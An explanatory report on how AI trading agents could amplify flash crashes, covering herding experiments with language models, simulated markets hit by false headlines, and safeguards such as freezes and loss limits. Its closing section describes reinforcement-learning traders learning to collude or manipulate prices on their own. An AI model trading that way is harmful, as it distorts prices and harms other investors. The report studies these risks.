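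The model multiplies large losses by 1 / (1 − r), the same form as the formula for the total fall in a flash crash, with r in place of g. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, so AI makes these losses 18 to 54% larger. A 2% fall would become a fall of 2.4 to 3.1%.

The result depends heavily on β. If β is zero, r is also zero, no matter how many institutions use AI or how similar their signals are. A positive β means that a low price damages the company itself, for example by making it more expensive to borrow. AI models then learn from the lower prices and become more pessimistic. Most of this takes much longer than a flash crash, during which the company's value by definition stays the same. Over those few minutes β is close to zero, and the model predicts no amplification. r also excludes the forced selling that g measures. The model therefore describes a slow decline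 better than the crash of 2010.

The other important assumption concerns λ′. If λ′ were constant, r would rise in proportion to adoption, but in the model r rises faster because λ′ falls as more institutions use AI. It falls because market makers can partly predict the AI traders' similar orders, so they need less protection against better-informed traders. But a lower price impact normally means a deeper and safer market. Meng and Chen define price impact as the inverse of market depth, yet describe its decline as a loss of depth. In the definition of g, the number of shares sold is multiplied by price impact. If λ′ were also a multiplier here, its decline would make the risk grow more slowly than adoption.

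The falling λ′ also has little effect on the extra loss. Suppose the shared error is as variable as the asset's value, adoption doubles from 35% to 70%, and r ends at 0.35. The extra loss then grows from 20% to 54%, compared with 21% to 54% if λ′ were constant. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from dividing by 1 − r, as in any model with feedback.

To test the model, Meng and Chen used the quarterly holdings that large US investors report to the SEC. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the following six years. The average overlap between investors' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Index investing and the growth of a few giant technology companies could also have caused these increases, though Meng and Chen tried to account for both factors. Quarterly holdings can't show who sold in the same minute. The researchers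 had no order data, so their figures for price movements within a day come from the model.

Meng and Chen then simulated a market with 500 institutions to compare possible remedies. Limiting the weight institutions gave to AI relative to human judgement was the most effective single measure, reducing volatility by 26%. Capping the correlation between AI signals helped only modestly. Slowing AI traders made large losses worse, because they withdrew and slower traders could not replace them.

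The study calls the limit on AI's weight a human-in-the-loop rule, although people do not approve individual orders. The limit helps partly because the model assumes that people's errors are independent. If everyone asked the same chatbot before deciding, much of the benefit would probably disappear.

### Do language models copy the crowd?

Copying other traders can be sensible. Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, its price is fixed at 50, and each trader gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders get tips that the asset is worth 100, so they buy. The third gets a tip that it is worth 0, but can infer the first two tips from the earlier purchases, so it still makes sense to buy. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the asset is worth 0, there is a 9% chance that the first two tips are both wrong and everyone buys it.

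In a real market, the price rises as people buy. If the price fully reflects what earlier trades revealed, each trader does best by following their own private tip. Copying earlier traders is profitable only if the price adjusts too slowly, for example because the market maker doubts that the buyers know anything.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models copy in this way. In a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, 32 finance professionals in London had traded such an asset. Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with four language models instead of people. In each round, every agent saw the price and the earlier trades, and stated what it would do after a good tip and after a bad one.

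| Decision | People, full price adjustment | AI, full price adjustment | People, slow price adjustment | AI, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tip, good or bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Copy the majority regardless of the tip | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trade against the majority regardless of the tip | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

In most of the remaining cases, the trader chose not to trade after one or both tips. The AI figures are averages across the four models. For people, the split between copying and opposing the majority is an estimate.

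The AI agents never copied earlier traders, even in the roughly one third of cases where copying would have been profitable. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. An agent reasoned that it should sell because a bad tip made the asset worth 30. Given the earlier purchases, the asset was worth about 83 even after a bad tip. The agent avoided the herd because it ignored useful information, not because it had better judgement.

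The same habit sometimes made agents buy after a steep fall. In one session, a series of sales had driven the price from 50 down to about 16. Two agents would have bought even after a bad tip, because they still thought a bad tip meant the asset was worth 30. In a flash crash, such buyers would help stop the fall. But in this case, the earlier sales suggested that the asset was worthless.

Firms that use AI for trading will presumably try to make it more profitable. When Hansen and Lee told the agents in which situations copying would be profitable, the agents copied in 47% of decisions, and their average profit was about four times as high. In a simulation based on these decisions, prices usually reached the asset's true value faster. In rare cases, a run of wrong tips started a cascade, and the price stayed far from the true value.

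The experiment provides little evidence on whether agents react alike, because the researchers gave each one a separate tip. An agent that always follows its tip offers no protection if everyone has the same tip. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that traders who use AI to interpret news may end up with more similar information.

In one variation, the researchers used red for good tips and green for bad ones, and Claude 3.5 misread every tip. It bought after bad tips and sold after good ones, which none of the models had done with the original colours. Many funds using that model would have made the same mistake at the same time. The newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. All four models are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

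According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), agents built on different models can still imitate one another through the trades they observe. The paper proposes dividing agents into groups that see different environments, or designing them so that they don't defer more to others under stress. No experiment has tested whether they do defer more under stress.

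### Investors who leave a fund together

People sometimes sell because they expect others to sell, even if nobody has better information. This can happen in a mutual fund that owns assets it cannot sell quickly. Suppose 100 investors each own one share of a fund, which must sell $1.20 of assets for every $1 it pays to investors who leave. If half of them leave, the fund uses up 60% of its assets, and the other half share the remaining 40%. Each investor who stays has lost 20%, even if nothing was wrong with the fund's investments. The more people an investor expects to leave, the more reason that investor has to leave too.

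In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) placed two kinds of AI investors in this situation. Some were language models, and others used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a score for each action and updates it after seeing the result.

When economic conditions were clearly good, the Q-learning investors and the language models all stayed, and when conditions were clearly bad, they all left, as theory predicts. In between, the right choice depended on what the others did. The Q-learning investors settled on a common cut-off, so either all of them left or none did. The language models made different predictions about what the others would do, even with identical prompts, so only some left.

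The Q-learning investors' agreement became harmful when there was a risk that the fund's investment would fail completely. This risk should have made no difference, because average returns were unchanged. But after a few large losses, the programs seldom tried staying again, so they never learned that it usually paid. They all left even when everyone would have been better off staying. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a "lose-lose" outcome, unlike collusion, in which the programs gain from coordinating.

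The language models avoided this mistake because they reasoned about average returns. But they behaved more alike when each received its own imprecise information about the economy. They then formed a shared belief about what the others would do, and nearly all used the cut-off that theory predicts.

Anand and colleagues conclude that the effect on stability depends on the type of AI. Mutual fund redemptions are slower than a flash crash, but market makers face a similar choice. A market maker who keeps buying while others withdraw is likely to lose the most. If reinforcement learning teaches market-making programs to withdraw after a few bad losses, they could all withdraw at once, but the experiment did not test trading in an order book.

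### The IMF's warning and the case for diversity

The IMF has moved from general concern to a specific prediction. Its October 2024 Global Financial Stability Report, according to a summary published by interest.co.nz, said that trading algorithms handle large trades more efficiently but also linked them to flash crashes such as the one in May 2010. Hansen and Lee note that the report listed herding among the main risks of generative AI.

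In a July 2026 essay, Adrian wrote that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems "reacting in parallel to the same information". As evidence, Adrian cites IMF analysis showing that some AI-based funds adjust their portfolios much faster than traditional funds. Fast adjustment can contribute to a crash, but it doesn't show that the funds sell the same things at the same time. Adrian also calls AI's effect on markets so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive" and says that AI could make decisions more diverse if it is well governed.

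According to Insurance Journal (2026), the Bank of England is testing whether herding by AI agents could amplify selloffs. A Federal Reserve official said in late 2025 that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability. At the Jackson Hole conference in August 2026, the economist Markus Brunnermeier argued that AI traders make the market's reactions more erratic because people cannot retrace how these traders reach decisions.

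Some experimental evidence supports the optimistic view. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models in a simple laboratory market with six traders and found a wide range of behaviour across models. A market with several kinds of AI might therefore react less uniformly than one with copies of a single model. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prediction-market prices and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the models' errors and the markets' errors. This suggests that adding AI to a market of people could bring in some independent judgement, although the benefit would shrink if AI replaced most of the people.

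Zhang's data also suggest that language models do not readily switch to recommending sales when prices fall. Between 7 October and 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq-100 index of large technology-heavy companies fell 19.7% and Nvidia's shares fell 47.1%. Across all periods that followed a fall in the index, the three models still unanimously recommended buying in 95.6% of their joint calls. Agents that followed this advice would have supported prices, at least until they ran out of money.

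But shared optimism could lead to a different kind of crash. If thousands of agents buy the same shares on similar advice, they will own similar portfolios. If prices fall, their loss limits may make them all sell at once, even while the language models still recommend buying. Zhang's daily calls cannot show what the models would do during a ten-minute fall.

Real markets offer only indirect evidence that AI traders react alike. According to a study that Zhang cites, trading in companies that are hard to analyse became more one-sided after ChatGPT launched. One would expect this if investors relied on the same model, but many other things changed in the same period.

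The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. The project is a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The BIS plans to compare them with rule-based agents, look for causes of correlated behaviour and see what happens under stress. The project started in June 2026 and has no reported findings yet.

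### When similar reactions cause a flash crash

Traders who react alike do not always cause a crash. If 1,000 agents all read the news of a failed drug trial correctly, they only speed up a justified fall in the company's share price. More varied traders might take an hour to reach the same price. The faster fall hurts investors who are slow to sell, but those who buy during that hour no longer pay too much.

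The outcome depends largely on what the agents have in common:

| What the agents share | Likely effect on the price |
|---|---|
| A correct reading of real news | Falls quickly and stays down |
| An exaggerated reading of real news | Falls too far and recovers partly |
| A false report or the same misreading | Falls and recovers once others notice the mistake |
| Loss limits that the falling price triggers | Falls further and recovers when the forced selling ends |

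The last two can produce a flash crash, but only if the agents sell faster than buyers arrive. In the pension fund example, the order book held offers to buy 2,300 shares. If 1,000 agents each sell three shares in the same second, they use up all of those offers. If they spread the same sales over an hour, only 50 shares reach the market each minute, and market makers can probably absorb them.

Language-model agents are slow and vary in speed, so even those that reach the same decision may not sell at the same moment. These differences in timing disappear if a vendor runs all of its customers' agents on the same schedule, or if the agents place stop-loss orders at the same price. Those orders trigger as soon as the market reaches that price, however slow the agents are.

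Human approval of individual orders would do little to prevent this kind of crash, because a customer who sees only an order for three shares has no reason to reject it.

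## Language-model traders in simulated markets

A false report can make many traders act at once, and this happened long before language models could trade. Three well-known cases differ greatly in size:

| | Emulex, 25 August 2000 | Hacked AP account, 23 April 2013 | Tariff headline, 7 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The company was under investigation and its chief executive had resigned | Explosions at the White House had injured President Obama | President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs |
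| Price move | One share fell 59% | S&P 500 fell 0.93% | S&P 500 rose more than 7% |
| Change in market value | $2.2 billion | $136.5 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| Time over which the value changed | 16 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

According to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), a former employee of the distributor Internet Wire used a false name to email the company a fake Emulex press release, which several news organisations republished. The share price then fell from $103.94 to $43.00 as 2.3 million shares traded, and Nasdaq halted trading. The hoax was public by the time trading resumed later that day, and the price recovered to close at $105.75.

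In 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency. The index fell, then returned to its earlier level within minutes. The figures in the table come from Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). Wang and Saxena attribute the fall to automated systems that traded on the headline before anyone had checked it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the speed of the crash and the secrecy of trading programs make such causal claims difficult, according to the academic article *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*.

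The 2025 headline caused the reverse of a flash crash by pushing prices up. In a television interview that morning, a White House adviser had been non-committal when asked about a pause in tariffs. An X account with about 1,100 followers posted a false version of the answer at around 10:11 a.m., and traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering a minute later, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). A much larger account repeated it, CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The index gave up nearly all of its gain when the White House denied the story, according to Roberts's *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (2025). AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) reports that the confusion lasted less than half an hour.

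Many investors use software that scans headlines for signals to buy or sell, according to a news report that Axios linked to. But people were fooled too, including journalists whose job was to check the claim. No public record separates the programs' trades from the people's in any of the three cases. Researchers can separate them in a simulation, though only in a much simpler market.

### How three models traded one position

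Wang and Saxena first tested how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, trade a single holding. Each model received 108 descriptions of a market in which it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil, and had to reply with one order to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The descriptions also varied in the price change over the last five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and in whether the holding was new or already showed a 3% loss. Each model answered every description three times.

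After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The researchers then gave DeepSeek and Luna other bad news, either a lowered profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation. Both models still sold in most cases, even when a longer prompt added analysts' summaries and a risk manager who urged caution.

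The models behaved very differently when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and the holding showed a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall if the holding was new, but sometimes sold if it showed a loss. A market full of DeepSeek agents would therefore have a higher feedback strength. Luna agents could start a crash but not deepen it.

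The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes, with small changes to some of the names. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model sold:

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from AP's account, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

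Luna usually held after the AP and Pentagon reports, which its replies described as needing confirmation. It showed no such caution about the Emulex release, which looked like an ordinary company announcement.

Gemini's result for the AP tweet depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. The researchers had replaced his name with "the President". When they restored it, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and in most of its other replies it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had apparently memorised the event, and that would not help it against a new hoax.

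Selling was reasonable given the information in the prompt, since a real accounting investigation often lowers a share price. The models also had to answer at once and could not search for a second report. An agent with web access might do better if it searched before trading and other outlets had not already copied the story.

### The simulated market

The measured decisions then went into a simulated market with one share, which trades for an hour in steps of one second. In each step

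price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ is the price impact. It starts at $0.0004 per share, so one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. As prices become more volatile, λ rises up to fivefold, which imitates the thinning of the order book in 2010.

The share is worth exactly $100 throughout. Simple programs called value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price is below $100, and sell on the same scale when it is above. If somebody sells steadily, the price drops until the value traders are buying as fast as the seller is selling. At that point

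gap below $100 = shares sold per second / 80

In one test, a program sells 120,000 shares over 600 seconds, or 200 a second. The formula gives a gap of $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. Random noise explains the difference, because it moves the hour's lowest price by about 0.1% even when nothing else happens. A second program, meant to resemble the 2010 crash, sells 220,000 shares over 300 seconds, or 733 a second. The formula gives a gap of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%.

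Price impact does not appear in the formula. In this market, it affects how quickly the price reaches the gap, but the depth of a steady fall depends only on the value traders. They always buy on the same scale, however severe the fall, whereas many buyers left the market during the 2010 flash crash.

Each agent in the simulation holds 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, which is about how long TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, takes to make one in its fastest configuration. The agents' turns are spread over that interval. Wang and Saxena ran most settings 50 times and counted a fall in price to at least 5% below the true value as a flash crash.

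### Crashes after a false headline

Ten minutes into the hour, the false report of an SEC investigation appears and reaches about 93% of the agents. Without any agents, it has almost no effect on the price. With DeepSeek agents, the risk rises steeply as their number grows:

| Number of agents | Shares they hold | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
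| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 100% |

The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. Even 300 agents together held fewer than the 120,000 shares that the market absorbed with a fall of 2.6%. They did more damage because they sold in large pieces and within four minutes instead of ten.

About 187 of 200 agents see the headline and sell 56,000 shares in 240 seconds, or 233 a second. At that rate, the formula gives a gap of only $2.92, well short of a crash. But each agent sells its whole holding at once, so several orders sometimes arrive within a few seconds. If λ has already risen fivefold, each of those orders lowers the price by 60 cents.

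Two variations of the experiment fit this explanation. With 200 agents, the crashes disappeared when the researchers kept λ constant, and also when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. With 400 agents, neither change prevented any crashes, because the average rate of selling implies a gap of $5.83, which is enough on its own to cause a crash.

In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline while the models were still reasoning. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, much like prices in the 2010 flash crash. The agents' investors did 5.2% worse on average than if they had held their shares.

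These runs used a table of the models' earlier answers, which might have missed how a model responds to prices that its own sales have moved. To check this, the researchers had Luna make every decision live for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same rates as with the table.

### Crashes that the agents made deeper

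No false news is necessary if a model sells because the price is falling. When the larger selling program started a crash, DeepSeek agents joined in:

| DeepSeek agents | Time between decisions | Depth of the crash | Equivalent g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.2% | 0 |
| 200 | 240 seconds | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 | 240 seconds | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 | 240 seconds | 23.7% | 0.61 |
| 400 | 60 seconds | 35.9% | 0.74 |

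The last column gives the feedback strength that would turn an initial fall of 9.2% into the final fall. Faster agents made the crash deeper even though the model's answers were the same. At 240 seconds, many of the agents' sales came near the end of the selling program, but at 60 seconds they came while the program was still selling heavily. The value traders buy at a fixed pace, so they could not keep up with the program's sales and the agents' sales together. Making language models faster would therefore not make such a market safer.

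The agents could also turn a modest fall into a crash. The smaller selling program lowered the price by 2.6% on its own, but with 300 DeepSeek agents it led to a flash crash in 94% of runs. It took 800 Gemini agents, which did some buying as the price fell, to reach a similar rate. Luna agents made no difference because they did not react to prices.

These results are less certain than those for the headline, because they rest on nine answers from each model in each market state. Wang and Saxena redrew the nine answers at random to see how much this mattered. The 17.3% fall stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most redraws. But the crash rate for 300 DeepSeek agents after the smaller program ranged from 40% to 100%, and the rate for 800 Gemini agents from 0% to 100%.

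### Safeguards outside the model

The researchers then added safeguards one at a time, with 400 agents. For DeepSeek, the average deepest fall was:

| Safeguard | False headline | Smaller selling program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limits that halt the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
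| Second news source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause (LULD) only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The automatic freeze blocks the agents' orders for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by more than three times the standard deviation of price changes in a calm minute. Software triggers it without input from the language model. With the simulator's settings, this threshold is roughly 20 cents, so the freeze begins after only a few agents have sold. It was the only single safeguard that worked well against all three shocks.

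The loss limits, enforced by software, cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full holding. The limits kept the agents from deepening the 2010-sized crash at all, because those that would have sold had already reached their limit. They worked less well against the headline, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Of those runs, 6% still ended in a flash crash.

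Requiring a second news source stopped agents from acting on the false headline but did nothing when they were reacting to prices. The check also had to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. This suggests that one careful broker could not protect a stock that customers of many careless brokers also hold.

In real episodes, an agent might easily have found a second source. Several news organisations republished the Emulex release, and in 2025 an agent that required two sources could have counted both CNBC and Reuters, although Reuters was citing CNBC. The check would have to trace where each outlet got the story, which takes time and may be impossible in the first few minutes. The freeze and loss limits don't depend on judging the news, and together they prevented every crash in the headline runs, even when the source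 check failed for half of the agents.

Nobody approved orders or watched the agents in any of these tests. Two preset limits still kept the price close to where it would have been without the agents, which supports the view that giving up human approval need not make crashes worse. But the simulation is an easy test of the freeze, because the freeze blocks only the agents while the value traders keep buying. If market makers used the same trigger, it could remove buyers just as prices fell, as their automatic pauses did in 2010.

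### Stop-loss orders and halted agents

The researchers also tried a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares at the same 3% threshold instead of halting the agent. It turned 400 of 450 shocks into price collapses of more than 50%.

Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold, and the language model's slowness no longer spread the orders out. If all 400 agents sell in the same second, they sell 120,000 shares, which lowers the price by $48 even at the lowest price impact. The freeze did not help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

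The size of these collapses partly reflects the simulator's simple price rule. On a real US exchange, price bands would block trades so far below the recent price. The comparison between halting and selling is still useful for brokers. A stop-loss protects an investor who is almost alone in using it, but if hundreds of investors in a thinly traded share set one at the same level, each investor's sale makes the others' losses worse.

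A halted agent cannot sell even when bad news is true, so the researchers also tested an 8% drop in the share's true value. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price settled at the new value.

That test had a single drop in value the investors could not have avoided. If a company goes bankrupt over several days, an early sale saves money, so a halt that nobody lifts could be expensive. It would make sense for a person to review a halted agent soon afterwards, since people have time to make that kind of decision.

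### The cost of false halts

A sensitive freeze also stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the ordinary trades of 400 DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times on average. Each freeze lasts 10 minutes, so they could not trade for about 6 minutes of the hour. Gemini agents traded more and triggered it 2.4 times, which would block them for up to 24 minutes.

Wang and Saxena then raised the trigger from three to five standard deviations. False halts dropped to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the loss limits, the looser freeze still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its depth without agents.

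A ten-minute delay hardly matters to an investor whose agent trades twice a day, but an agent that trades all day would miss many opportunities, and its owner would have a reason to switch to a broker with a looser limit. The rate of false halts in real markets could also be quite different from the simulated rate, because the simulated noise is the same all day, whereas real prices move much more just after the opening than at midday.

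### Why the exchange pause never started

In the simulation's simplified version of LULD, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes, and trading pauses once the price has stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. With 200 or 400 agents, the false headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs.

This is because the average falls along with the price. Suppose the price stays at $100 for a minute and then slides steadily to $92 over the next four. The average over those five minutes is $96.80, so the lower edge of the band is $91.96. The share has lost 8% without reaching that edge. The language models' slowness spreads the sales over four minutes, which helps the fall avoid triggering a rule designed for faster crashes.

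The band reduced the average fall after the headline from 9.6% to 8.2%. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused about twice per run, and the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents was 12.9% instead of 17.3%, still deeper than the 9.2% fall without agents.

### How much depends on the set-up

The original experiment has identical agents with the same prompt, the same size of holding and the same pace. The researchers changed these features one at a time. The table gives the share of runs in which the false headline caused a flash crash:

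| Change | 200 DeepSeek agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Holdings of different sizes | 100% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor in the prompts | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Value traders twice as active | 0% | 100% |
| Decisions every 60 to 600 seconds, varying by agent | 0% | 13% |

With most of the changes, a crash requires more agents but can still happen. The five types of investor, such as a cautious retiree or a day trader, made the agents less alike after the headline but also introduced a new danger. Luna agents had never reacted to price changes, but they sold as prices fell when the prompt described a trader who follows trends. With 400 Luna agents of mixed types, the smaller selling program caused a flash crash in every run.

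Varying the agents' decision times had by far the largest effect, because it spread their sales over ten minutes instead of four. Real customers' agents probably run on different schedules, so a crash rate of 13% may be more realistic for 400 agents than 100%. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs, even with varied timing.

This result also suggests that requiring human approval could reduce the risk of a crash even if nobody ever rejected an order, because customers check their phones at different times. A customer who sees bad news and a proposed sale may well approve it, just as many Emulex shareholders sold on bad news in 2000. But if 400 customers approved their sales at random moments over an hour, the market would receive about 33 shares a second, and the formula gives an average gap of only 42 cents. A random delay imposed by the broker might do the same while demanding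 less of the customer's attention, though no one has tested either idea in this market.

The size of the holdings matters too. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one share, which is probably more than most people would entrust to a new AI agent. Wang and Saxena did not test smaller holdings directly, but they did test deeper markets, and in their equations a market ten times deeper is equivalent to holdings one tenth the size. If each agent held $3,000, it would therefore take about 3,000 agents to make a crash near-certain in the original market, and 2,000 would seldom cause one. Three thousand is 2% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 3,000 would have to hold the same thinly traded share and have no safeguards.

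Two other simplifications could make the simulated market either too fragile or too stable. The market has only one share, so traders can't compare its price with those of similar companies, but a fall also can't spread to other shares. The value traders know the share's true value exactly, so they don't hesitate as real buyers would after a report of accounting fraud. But they also never buy more than the fixed scale allows when the share becomes a bargain.

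The agents have no estimate of what the share is worth. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced traders who buy and sell at random with language-model traders, which correctly identified the gap between the price and the true value and traded to close it. The price stayed closer to the true value as the number of these traders increased. So the same kind of agent can cause a crash or help to end one, depending on whether it acts on a headline or on a sound estimate of value. After a hoax, agents would need to form that estimate while the news was still in doubt.

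### A simulation of bitcoin crashes

A second simulation, described in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), modelled trading in bitcoin perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that people often trade with borrowed money. Before the simulation began, the language model Mistral 7B suggested how four kinds of trader might behave, for example how large their orders would be and how often they would cancel them. It did not trade itself. The four kinds were trend followers, traders who buy after falls, market makers, and traders who act at random.

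The researchers based the prompts on data from 66 sharp falls between 2020 and 2024, then ran a market of 100 simulated traders 500 times:

| Source of the traders' settings | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| Language model | 17.6% |
| Values from earlier studies | 15.2% |
| Random values from wide ranges | 0.8% |

The language model's settings produced far more crashes than random settings, but the difference from the values in earlier studies is small enough to be due to chance. A crash here means a price fall of at least 1.93% within one second, with or without a recovery. This is much faster and shallower than the crashes of Wang and Saxena, so the crash rates are not comparable.

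Pham and colleagues also estimate that reducing "leverage amplification" would lower the crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%. Their measure multiplies the speed of the price change by its acceleration and divides by volatility. It doesn't include borrowing, so the estimate doesn't support limiting how much traders can borrow. They also derived the estimate from a statistical model of the existing runs and did not rerun the market with less leverage. They restrict their causal claims to the simulator, which lacks the most extreme price changes of the real market and has no data on forced liquidations.

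Both simulations assume that liquidity shrinks as volatility rises, which is partly why both produce crashes. In the bitcoin market, the simulated market makers cancel their offers when prices become too volatile. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, keeping the price impact constant reduced the 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 13.4%. These results agree with the history of real crashes, but they are not independent evidence that shrinking liquidity worsens crashes, because the researchers built that effect into their models.

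### From simulated runs to real crashes

The bitcoin runs each start from the conditions of a real sharp fall, and the headline runs each contain a false report, so none of these percentages forecasts how often crashes will happen. The 92% for 200 agents is the chance of a crash if somebody publishes a convincing false report, that many similar agents hold the same thinly traded share, and no safeguard stops them.

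How often such crashes would happen depends on how many such reports appear each year and how often they concern a share that enough unprotected agents hold. Suppose there are 20 reports a year and one in 50 concerns such a share. If each of these causes a crash, there will be 0.4 crashes a year, or one every two and a half years. If agents become so popular that one in five reports concerns such a share, there will be four crashes a year. These numbers are invented, because there are no public figures on how many agents hold each share or what limits their brokers enforce.

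The simulation is more informative about how the risk might grow. Going from 100 agents to 200 raised the crash rate from 2% to 92%. If real markets have a similar threshold, years without an AI-driven crash would be weak evidence of safety once more people hand their trading to agents. Shares in small companies with few buyers would reach the threshold long before shares in the large companies that dominate the main indices, so the first such crashes might attract little attention.

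## AI traders that learn to collude or manipulate prices

The language-model agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation reacted to news and prices but did not try to influence other traders. A program that learns from its own profits might start to do so without being told to. It could learn that it earns more when it and its rivals all trade less, which economists call collusion even if nobody has agreed to anything. It could also learn to push a price away from the share's value, so that other traders follow and it can profit from their mistake.

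### How a program learns from profit

When a trading program uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, its reward is the profit from each order. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how profitable each action a is in each situation s. The situation might consist of the last price and some private information about the company, and the action might be to buy 300 shares. The estimate covers the immediate profit and what the program can earn afterwards. After each trade, the program updates it:

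new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much a single result counts, and ρ is the weight on future profits. "Best Q" is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation.

Suppose the program's estimate for buying 300 shares is $100, α is 0.1 and ρ is 0.95. It buys the shares and makes $20, and the best action in the next situation has an estimate of $90. These figures give a value of $20 + 0.95 × $90 = $105.50. The new estimate is 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $105.50 = $100.55.

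Early in training, the program chooses many of its orders at random. Later it experiments less and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The formula has no term for other traders, but their orders affect the program's profits, so it adapts to them.

### Why holding back can pay

Suppose two traders separately find out that a share priced at $10 is worth $11. The price rises by one cent for every ten shares they buy, and both pay the price that results from their combined orders.

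| What the traders do | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 each | $10.67 | $111 each |
| Both hold back | 250 each | $10.50 | $125 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 250 and 375 | $10.625 | $94 and $141 |

When two AI traders compete, each buys the amount that earns it the most, given what the other buys. They would both earn more if they both bought less, but then the price would stop 50 cents short of the share's value instead of 33 cents.

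A trader can make an extra $16 once by cheating. If the other trader responds by competing, the cheater loses about $14 in each round that the response lasts. Even with future profits weighted at 0.95, two rounds cost the cheater about $26, more than the $16 gained. But the response only works if the other trader detects the cheating, and the price may be the only evidence of it.

### Collusion without communication

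Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs would discover collusion on their own. Their simulated market extends a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. A few speculators know something about an asset's value, while other people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Economists call these unrelated orders noise because they move the price without containing information. In Kyle's model, the market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets a price.

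The speculators play this game over and over. Dou and colleagues describe each one as looking for the orders x that solve

V(s) = max { E[profit | s, x] + ρ × E[V(s′) | s, x] }

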